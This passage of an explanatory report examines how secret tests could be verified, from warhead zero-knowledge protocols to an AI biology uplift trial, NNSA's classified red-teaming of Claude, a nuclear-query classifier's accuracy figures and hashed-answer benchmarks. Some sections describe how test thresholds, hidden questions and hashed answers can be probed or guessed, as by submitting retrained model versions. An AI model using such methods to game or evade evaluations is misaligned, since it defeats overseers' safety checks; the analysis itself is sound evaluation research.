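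The host needs no preload or secret foil, because each warhead acts as the negative of the other. Brubaker gives no figures for how well the system rejects fakes. Vavrek and colleagues noted in 2017 that Sandia had not shown that the system would detect a substitute neutron source with a similar shape and strength. As with the Princeton method, one of the two items must already be known to be a genuine warhead.

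### What could go wrong in an inspection

Sandia had examined the Princeton protocol soon after its publication. On 3 September 2014, specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control went through it step by step (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). The specialists' main concern was that the protocol's secrecy depends on an almost perfect measurement.

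If the warhead stands slightly to one side of its position in the host's radiograph, the positive and negative images do not line up, and the edges of the warhead's parts appear. An error too small to notice in one test can become visible when the results of many are added together. Suppose misalignment adds 10 counts to a detector at N = 5,000, where the noise is 71. Over 1,000 inspections, the error adds up to 10,000 counts while the noise grows only to about 2,240, so the inspector could see the edge clearly.

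An error in the neutron dose also reveals the image. If the source runs 1% too long, each detector receives 1.01 × T instead of T, and its total becomes N + 0.01 × T. The surplus is a faint copy of the secret radiograph. If the source fails completely, the detectors contain only the preload, and the inspector sees the full negative.

A host can monitor the dose and align the items carefully, but the inspector has a reason to want an uneven image, which would confirm that the equipment can reject a false item. Running this test with a real preload would expose part of the warhead's image. Without the test, the host might present empty containers with flat preloads, and every comparison would match. The inspector would then depend entirely on the reference item being genuine and present at each comparison.

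Marleau and colleagues suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone counts their bubbles. The inspector could still see whether any detector's count differed from N, but not where that detector had been. They were unsure whether the spread of the counts alone would reveal something.

Glaser and Goldston proposed letting the host check the results first. Somebody photographs the detectors without developing the film. The host then examines the detectors in private for accidental leaks. If it finds none, it releases them, and the inspector compares them with the photographs. This prevents the host from altering the readings, but not from withholding them. A host that had presented a dummy could claim that the item was misaligned and refuse to release the result. Marleau and colleagues warn that any right to withhold results weakens the benefit of the inspector's random choice. The parties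 would at least need a rule that repeated refusals count as failures.

An inspector who saw only a pass or fail lamp would not see an uneven image, but even a single lamp can reveal a secret. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues simulated an item containing caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wanted to hide which of the two was present, which is one bit of information. How much the lamp reveals depends on what the inspector already knows, and with one setting of the acceptance limits it could reveal nearly 0.8 bits in the worst case. For example, an inspector who had narrowed the possibilities to a genuine cobalt item and a fake yttrium one would learn the isotope from the lamp.

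Despite these problems, the Sandia specialists considered the inspector's late choice valuable in itself. It works with any detector that can tell the items apart, and it gives the inspector evidence even if the host keeps control of the equipment. They were less convinced by the analogy with cryptography. A computer can repeat a challenge thousands of times, whereas each warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours. A zero-knowledge proof also convinces only the person who chose the challenges, because two people could easily invent a record of one. If governments wanted other countries to believe the result too, they would have to show that they had not agreed on it in advance.

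### Proofs about warhead records

Cryptographers can use ordinary digital zero-knowledge proofs when the statement to be proved is about data rather than a physical object. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) apply these proofs to the databases in which the United States and Russia already track their own warheads. They aim to let each country check that the other's records, including those for tactical warheads, follow treaty rules.

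Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that give the time, location, status, replaceable components, operation and people involved. Whenever a warhead is moved or serviced, its owner adds an entry and sends the other country two things:

- **A commitment.** The owner hashes each field together with secret random data and combines the hashes into one short string. The string hides the entry but prevents the owner from changing it later. Each entry also includes the previous entry's string, so an altered record would break the chain.
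- **A proof.** This is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that a computer can check quickly. It shows that the hidden entry follows the agreed rules and fits the one before it.

One of their examples is a Russian warhead that travels by train between two sites, a journey that must take 72 to 80 hours under the treaty. If it takes 75 hours, Russia can prove that the time was within the limits without disclosing the sites or the dates. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia cannot produce that proof and has to mark the entry as an exception and explain the delay. The United States can then accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

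At agreed intervals, each country can also choose some of the other's commitments and ask to see particular fields. The United States might disclose that one entry records maintenance at Pantex and show that this was in the original commitment, while keeping the rest hidden. By default, the commitments do not show which entries belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

Neither government would trust a hash function that the other had chosen, so the system uses both an American and a Russian one. A cheater would have to defeat both to alter an entry unnoticed. The proofs also depend on shared numbers generated during a "trusted setup". Anyone who kept the secret data from that setup could forge proofs, so both countries would have to take part in it. The team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

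A valid proof shows that the records obey the rules, but the records could still be false. If an official entered a dummy as a warhead and gave it a plausible history, every proof would be valid. A warhead missing from the database would need no proofs. Perry and Zhukov argue that a country has strong reasons to keep its real database accurate, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons, and that satellites and other intelligence might expose a false one. A country could still keep a second, fake database, though this would be risky. An inspector would still have to measure the container at Pantex to confirm that it holds the warhead in the record.

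## A biology uplift trial reduced to a yes or no

An information barrier for an AI uplift trial would have to reduce weeks of work by dozens of people to a yes or no, whereas a warhead detector's lamp summarizes a few minutes of radiation counting on one object. The full results of the largest such trial in biology are public, so anyone can work out what a barrier would have released instead.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

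In the summer of 2025, 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to teach themselves five laboratory tasks in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured their ability to help rather than the strength of their safeguards.

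The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

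| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (a warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The bottom row compares four people out of 77 with five out of 76. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). Researchers usually call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%.

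Because so few people finished, the team afterwards ran a pooled analysis of all five tasks. It adjusts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, and uses each task's results to inform the estimates for the others. The team estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, access to the models multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate was higher because the model group had done better on most individual tasks. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports no statistically significant advantage and, in the next sentence, a "positive trend".

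### Four rules applied to the same data

If two governments had sealed this trial's data and agreed to release only a yes or no, they would have needed a rule for turning the data into that answer. Here are four invented rules, applied to the main result and the estimate for a typical task.

| Rule | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The models give uplift if the best estimate is above 1.25 | Yes | The estimate is 1.42 |
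| The models give uplift if the whole interval is above 1 | No | The interval starts at 0.74 |
| The models give uplift if the main result is significant | No | P = 0.759 |
| The models are acceptable if the whole interval is below 2 | No | The interval ends at 2.62 |

The trial did not show that the models are safe or that they are dangerous, because its interval runs from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. The answer is therefore "no" whether the question is if the trial showed the models to be "acceptable" or if it showed that they "give uplift".

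The parties would have to define "best estimate", which could mean 1.42 for a typical task, 1.32 for the core sequence or the observed ratio of 0.79. Using 0.79 would change the only "yes" to a "no". The ratio for growing cells is 1.246, which the paper's text rounds to 1.25, so whether it meets a limit of "at least 1.25" would depend on the number of decimal places used. The parties would also have to agree on which participants to include. The difference in growing cells was not significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025).

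A host that chose the rule after seeing the data could therefore choose the answer. To prevent this, the parties have to fix the rule beforehand, including the estimate, the tasks, the participants and the rounding. Registration helps, but Hong and colleagues still made several changes to their registered plans. For example, they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value, because the small amounts of material they had supplied made the first target unrealistic. They also replaced the main statistical test, which does not work properly with so few successes. They made both changes before learning who was in which group. Readers of the paper can check the reasons, but a rival who saw only a lamp could not, so an agreement would need a procedure for both sides to approve amendments while the groups are still secret.

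To fix the rule, a government has to show it to the other side, which reveals what that government fears. A government that insists on "best estimate above 1.25" worries more about missing a danger than about a false alarm, while one that insists on a statistically significant main result worries more about a false alarm. Its choice of tasks indicates which steps it thinks hold an attacker back, and its choice of participants indicates which attackers it has in mind. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and comes first. A government that shared this view would reveal it by asking for a trial with trained virologists. To reveal less, negotiators could look for limits that are already public, like the 500 g plutonium threshold at Los Alamos.

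The type of test can matter more than the rule. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on novices who worked on biology problems at a computer instead of in a laboratory. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The ratio of the two percentages is lower, about 3.4, so the parties would have to specify which ratio they mean. On these figures, all three uplift rules give "yes" and the models fail the acceptability test. One set of problems, which required long written answers about virology, was an exception, with the group without models scoring slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534).

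### How many people a clear answer needs

The laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between groups at the success rates it found. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Active Site points out that with actual rates near 6%, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Three more successes in the model group would have raised the observed ratio from 0.79 to 1.38.

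The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference between p₁ and p₂ (80% power). For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 317 people per group. A test for improvement only, like the one in the trial, needs about 250. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

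Under the significance rule, a dishonest state that wants to claim its model is below the agreed limit can usually get a "no" simply by recruiting too few people. Requiring the whole interval to be below 2 removes this temptation, because a small trial produces a wide interval and fails. But an honest host would then need a large trial. If the models made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, the host would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of passing, by a similar calculation. At 39 four-hour sessions each, the two groups together would spend more than 140,000 hours in the laboratory.

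A host could save money by using easier tasks, since higher success rates give more precise estimates, but this creates another loophole because a high baseline limits how large the ratio can get. In the internet group, 55% of people succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Even a very dangerous model would stay under a limit of 2 on that task. A limit on the ratio therefore makes sense only with a set range for the baseline success rate.

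New models may also appear before a large trial ends. During the eight weeks in 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the team gave participants access to both. Participants could switch freely between the three companies' models. This was realistic, but it means the result does not apply to any single model. To make a claim about its own model, a host would have to run the trial with that model alone and keep it unchanged to the end.

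### What people have to do outside the box

A sealed computer could apply the agreed rule to the table of results and light a lamp to show yes or no, but it could not confirm that the table describes what happened in the laboratory, because much of that depends on people.

**Recruitment.** The organizers advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. Even so, each standard deviation on a reasoning test nearly doubled the odds of success at growing cells, so a host could raise or lower the success rate in both groups through its choice of recruits. Putting the most able people in one group would have been harder, because an independent statistician assigned the groups using public random numbers from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology.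 The draw times were sometimes registered in advance, so outsiders can check that nobody repeated those draws. A foreign inspector would probably want to contribute part of the random number, as each side does for the TRIS signature.

The organizers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, but four of its 76 members admitted in exit surveys that they had occasionally used AI for help with the study. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Undetected use would make the comparison group look better and the uplift look smaller, so a host that wanted to hide uplift would benefit from supervising that group laxly. It would also benefit from training the model group badly. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The team acknowledges that novices who were more proficient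 with AI might have achieved more.

**Grading.** Participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two couriers who knew the group assignments collected the samples, and graders who did not know the assignments received them in mixed batches. Instruments made most of the measurements, and a host could seal those instruments much as the Russians sealed the AVNG. But even a perfect instrument cannot determine whether a sample came from the participant named on the record, or whether a courier swapped it on the way. Seals, cameras and inspectors in the room would help.

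Inspectors could have watched this trial, because its tasks were harmless and an advisory board that included national security experts had approved publication. An open report on such a trial is more convincing than a yes-or-no lamp. If the tasks were secret, the inspectors would have to stay outside and accept the host's account of all three stages.

Openness also allowed other researchers to correct the interpretation of the trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND. The original paper's data suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the main obstacle seemed to be practical skill. But the notebooks showed that many people had requested the right materials along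 with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

The correction leaves the trial's yes-or-no result unchanged, since the same 12 people succeeded, but it changes what a government should expect next. Lack of practical skill might persist from one model to the next, but much of the difficulty came from wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A state that received a sealed "no" in 2025 would have had an accurate answer, but nothing would have warned it that the answer might soon be out of date.

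### How repeated answers leak

A single yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit of information. But an inspector who is allowed to change the threshold and ask again can soon work out a model's secret score. Suppose the score is 37 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Is the score at least... | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 51? | No | 0–50 |
| 25? | Yes | 25–50 |
| 38? | No | 25–37 |
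| 31? | Yes | 31–37 |
| 34? | Yes | 34–37 |
| 36? | Yes | 36–37 |
| 37? | Yes | 37 |

Each answer removes about half of the remaining scores. Seven answers have 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations, which is enough to identify any of the 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100. If scores can include decimals, seven answers narrow the range to about 0.8 of a point.

The first answer from an uplift trial takes months, but each later one takes seconds because the data already exist. Even without openly moving a threshold, an inspector who received the answers to all four rules above would learn that the best estimate is over 1.25 and that the interval stretches from 1 or lower to 2 or higher, which is a fair summary of the secret result. Separate answers on growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus would expose the models' weak points.

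Secrets can also leak in the opposite direction if the test questions are hidden from the model's owner. The owner could submit several versions of the model, each retrained to forget a different subject, and see which ones change the lamp. After a few rounds, the owner would know roughly what the test covers.

The parties could limit both kinds of leak by agreeing on one threshold, one set of tasks, and caps on how many times each side may ask and how many model versions it may submit. Adding random errors to the answers would give the secret only limited protection, because an inspector could average out independent errors by asking repeatedly. The errors would also make the lamp less useful as evidence.

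### Company thresholds as attributes

AI companies have published thresholds for biological risk, and governments might be tempted to adopt one as their agreed limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before release for any model that reaches its "High" level. Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, gives the definition of CB-1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the current version of CB-2.

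| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Help that counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | "Significantly" helping them to make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons | None in the definition |
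| Anthropic CB-2 | Developers of novel weapons | Replacing world-leading specialists from start to finish | The specialists' own expertise |

An attribute needs a numerical threshold, and none of the three definitions contains one. The 2025 trial's estimate was 1.4, with an interval that includes 1, so the result could support either a yes or a no on whether the models gave "meaningful" or "significant" help.

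OpenAI's "High" comes closest to an attribute because it specifies both the novice and a 2021 baseline. However, testers can no longer give people the internet of 2021. The trial's comparison group used the 2025 internet without AI, including any instructional videos posted since 2021, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The uplift measured in the trial may therefore be smaller than it would be against OpenAI's baseline.

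CB-1 is harder to test because it includes deploying the weapon, which no trial with volunteers could cover. CB-2 is the least suitable of the three because there is no agreed reference for a weapon that nobody has made. A harmless task can imitate the production of a known virus, but for a new weapon, specialists would have to judge whether a model could replace people like themselves.

The companies designed these thresholds for people to interpret, not for a red or green lamp. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. Vague wording lets them combine different kinds of evidence and act before they have proof. For example, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach "High" and was already preparing precautions. *CB Threat Models* says that Claude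 Mythos Preview has "likely" crossed CB-1. This is a sensible basis for caution inside a company, but a rival government cannot check the judgement behind "likely", and a red or green lamp cannot express it.

Companies can also change their thresholds on their own. Anthropic's earlier version of CB-2 covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and ConductAtlas reports that the company called the new wording a clarification. Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for AI research in April 2026, which it likewise did not consider a significant change to the policy. In August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its whole framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* had already criticized earlier versions of both companies' policies as underspecified.

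To turn "High" into an attribute, two governments would have to replace "meaningful" with a number and attach a full trial plan. They might agree that a model passes if, among 460 novices per group, the whole interval for completing three named tasks lies below 2. A computer could apply that rule without judgement. But the tasks would be harmless substitutes, and someone would still have to decide how well success at them predicts success with a real weapon. The people best qualified to decide know how real weapons work and could not explain their reasoning to the other side.

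## The US nuclear agency's classified tests of Claude

The United States has already tested an AI model against secret weapons knowledge and released some of the results. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, began examining whether Anthropic's Claude models could help people make nuclear weapons. Officials who knew the secrets decided what the company could see, without an information barrier of the kind used for nuclear warheads.

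### A year in a top secret environment

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists red-teamed first Claude 3 Sonnet and then the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had run in one before. This presumably let the specialists ask classified questions without sending them to the company.

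Anthropic could not have run these tests alone because it lacked the knowledge to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. The government soon made such testing a standing task for the agency. An October 2024 presidential memorandum directed the Department of Energy to lead, through NNSA, testing of leading AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

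Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, citing the sensitivity of the work, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The public therefore does not know whether Claude gave any uplift, on which tasks, or compared with what baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four categories of catastrophic risk, including two for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons.

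### Why nuclear tests are harder to share than biology tests

The US Atomic Energy Act can restrict nuclear information from the moment somebody produces it, even if they copied nothing from a secret source. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *AI "Born Secret"?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

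A model's reply might fall under the same rule. If Claude had combined published physics into a workable design during a test, the government could have barred Claude's own developers from reading the reply. In the 2025 biology trial, by contrast, the researchers could read the participants' notebooks afterwards and correct their own explanation of why people had failed.

Secrecy also affects the earlier stages of a test. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports that experts warned at the outset that progress would be hard without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The organizers therefore set aside weapons development and asked whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or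 sabotage a civilian nuclear facility.

Even this narrower subject was difficult, because much of the information about threats and weak points at civilian sites is also sensitive or classified. Without it, a company struggles to work out how an attack might happen, design a test for the relevant abilities, and decide what score should count as dangerous, all of which an agreed limit on uplift would require.

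The experts also thought that a malicious actor's main obstacle was getting suitable material, whereas in biology and chemistry it is easier to identify knowledge that is harmful in itself. So a model might answer every question about nuclear weapons correctly and still give little uplift to a group that has no plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The same answers might help a state with its own stock much more. A nuclear uplift limit would therefore have to specify what the recipient already has, and negotiators might be reluctant to discuss that openly.

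The Frontier Model Forum hopes to develop tests that need no classified information, and argues that nuclear specialists can tell AI companies about credible threats without revealing sensitive details. NNSA had already tried something similar with Anthropic.

### Turning secret knowledge into a list

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA had to keep its weapons knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes a procedure that avoided sharing either.

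1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, meaning signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of invented ones, some concerning and some benign.
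4. Anthropic ran the invented prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. The agency checked whether the classifier's labels were right.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the partners repeated the cycle.

The list is the main information that NNSA shared from the classified work. Like the output of an information barrier, it is a small, agreed extract from a much larger secret. But a barrier applies a fixed rule to a measurement, while NNSA's specialists used their own judgement to decide what to include. Anthropic could not check whether they had withheld an important indicator as too secret to share.

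The checking in step 4 could have leaked a little more, because repeated verdicts on slightly altered prompts would show how the agency separates curious questions from dangerous ones. NNSA could prevent this by judging prompts only against the list it had already shared. Its verdicts would then reveal nothing new, but they also would not test the list against what the agency knows about real weapons. Anthropic does not say whether the agency's staff judged prompts only against the list.

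### What the 96% measures

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. In full, the classifier detected 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries, produced no false positives (benign prompts flagged by mistake) and had an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures all come from the invented prompts, which numbered more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

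Since the classifier flagged no benign prompts, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. Missed prompts made up 5.2% of the harmful ones and 3.8% of the whole set, so harmful prompts must have been about 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or 73%, of the set. For example, all three published figures would fit this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

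The overall accuracy depends on this mixture of harmful and benign prompts. With equal numbers of each, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. In real use, almost every conversation is benign, so a program that never flagged anything would score nearly 100%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a classifier's usefulness.

The absence of false positives is also weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of benign prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 85. Even a 1% rate would produce mostly false alarms if harmful conversations were rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 12 would be genuine.

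Such mistakes did appear once Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Summarizing several flagged conversations together then gave enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still performs well, but gives no error rates for real conversations.

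Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier, had entered during routine work. This is better evidence than another round of prompts written to test it, although Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were. Missed conversations are harder to study than false alarms because reviewers look at what the classifier has flagged and may never see what it let through.

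These figures measure a filter's ability to recognize a certain kind of conversation, not uplift. A filter could be excellent however much or little the model behind it knew about weapons. The partners have published no result on the original question of how much Claude could help a weapon-maker.

### Who can check the result

Outside experts would need the list of indicators, the prompts and the red-teaming findings to judge the result, and none of these is public. The classifier's score does not show whether the list is adequate, because NNSA wrote the list and checked the labels, and Anthropic generated the test prompts from NNSA's examples. If NNSA had overlooked a route to a weapon, or withheld it as too secret, the indicators, prompts and checks could all miss it, and the classifier might still score 96%.

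Anthropic could let outsiders try the classifier on questions drawn from published histories and textbooks. This would be like measuring an unclassified piece of plutonium in the AVNG, the Russian attribute machine, while displaying the readings. Outsiders would learn that the classifier works on material they can see. They would still have to trust its performance on secret material without checking it, and Anthropic offers them no equivalent of the AVNG's second run in secure mode.

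The partners worked without such checks because neither had much reason to deceive the other. A bad list would have left the government with a less safe model, and Anthropic would have been open to blame for a bad classifier. In the UK–Norway partners' terms, Anthropic relied more on trust in the agency's motives than on confidence from evidence.

A rival government would have no such reason for trust. It would notice that Anthropic sells Claude and that the agency wants American AI to succeed, so both benefit from favorable test results. If American officials gave China a similar list, Chinese specialists might suspect that it contained deliberate gaps or false leads. The Americans would probably cut the list further before sharing it, since a list that is safe to give an American company under government supervision may still reveal too much to a foreign weapons laboratory.

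### The partnership and its surroundings in 2026

An arrangement built on goodwill can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though some were given six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). The company had refused to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. At the time, Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

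An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether NNSA has tested any Claude model since. The government made at least one exception to its ban. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that the White House chief of staff personally approved continued supply to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency separate from NNSA.

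The order did not apply to the classifier, which runs on Anthropic's own systems. But the classifier's list of indicators came from tests of models released in 2024 and perhaps early 2025. If newer models can help with steps that the tested models could not, Anthropic would need the agency's specialists to tell it which new indicators to look for.

NNSA is now better equipped to work with commercial AI. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency authorized its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, in collaboration with Amazon. NNSA might use such a system to test other companies' models, though the announcement is about scientific work.

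Other parts of the government have become more secretive about AI tests. In June 2026, White House officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

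By August the White House had completed a voluntary framework under the order for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but a month later it had still not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. NNSA and Anthropic announced their partnership and gave a few figures, so outsiders know more about the nuclear classifier than they may ever learn about a test under the new framework.

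The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. Similarly, NNSA both wrote the indicators and judged the labels in its work with Claude.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and technical staff, and their funding does not depend on the companies whose models they would assess. Such an assessor could examine NNSA's list, prompts and findings and tell the American public whether this material supports the conclusion, without publishing any of it. A Chinese official would still need some way to check the finding himself, because one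 American institution would be vouching for another.

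## Hashed answers and sealed hardware in AI testing

A foreign official could check an AI test result himself if he could run the test without learning its answers. For language models, *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the answers only as hashes, which nobody can work backwards from, much as the punched-card system gave inspectors only the hash of a secret template. Websites protect passwords in the same way. When a user logs in, the site hashes the password and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who copies the site's records does not get the passwords.

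### Publishing questions with hashed answers

Bricman calls this kind of test a hashmark. Suppose a group of chemists wants to build one, and one of them contributes the harmless question "Which metal has the symbol W?"

1. The chemist hashes the answer, "tungsten", together with the text of the question. She sends the auditor the question and the hash, but not the word "tungsten". The other chemists do the same with their own questions.
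2. The auditor sends each chemist the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. Those who know an answer hash it in the same way, and the rest leave it blank.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few chemists answered, or for which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

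The third step lets the auditor check the quality of the test without knowing the answers. But hashes match only if the answers are identical, character by character. If the stored answer is "tungsten", then "Tungsten" would count as wrong, and so would "wolfram", another name for the same metal. Bricman therefore recommends questions with one narrow, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. This excludes much of what an uplift test needs to ask, such as why a cell culture failed to grow. There may be several good explanations, and an expert could word each of them in many ways.

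The answer also has to be hard to guess, because an attacker can hash one candidate after another until one matches. Bricman slows the attacker with a hash function that takes a lot of memory and computing. With one setting, each hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. There are only 118 known chemical elements, so an attacker would find the answer to the tungsten question within two hours. A list of 10,000 candidate answers would take about a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand cores.

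The hash includes the text of the question, so an attacker has to start again for each question. Even so, a thousand cores could search 10,000 candidate answers for each of 200 questions in about a day and a half. An honest developer needs 200 minutes on one core to hash a model's 200 replies. A slower hash function would delay the attacker and the developer in the same proportion, and a government has far more than a thousand cores. Bricman aimed to make guessing too expensive to be attractive compared with other ways of getting the information. This may work against a small group but is much less likely to stop a state.

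Language models make guessing easier still. If the right answer is among a model's 100 best guesses, an attacker can find it in 100 minutes on one core, even if the model's first answer is wrong. Bricman replies that such a model already had some of the knowledge, but he concedes that a bad actor would gain something from learning which guess is correct. A rival weapons laboratory would gain the most, since its scientists could draw up a short list of plausible answers themselves.

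### What a hashmark still reveals

Everyone can read the questions, and a list of questions about a weapon shows which steps in making it are difficult. Bricman also worries that the list could give people the idea of making one. He cites an article on al-Qaeda's computer files, according to which the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said they were simple to make.

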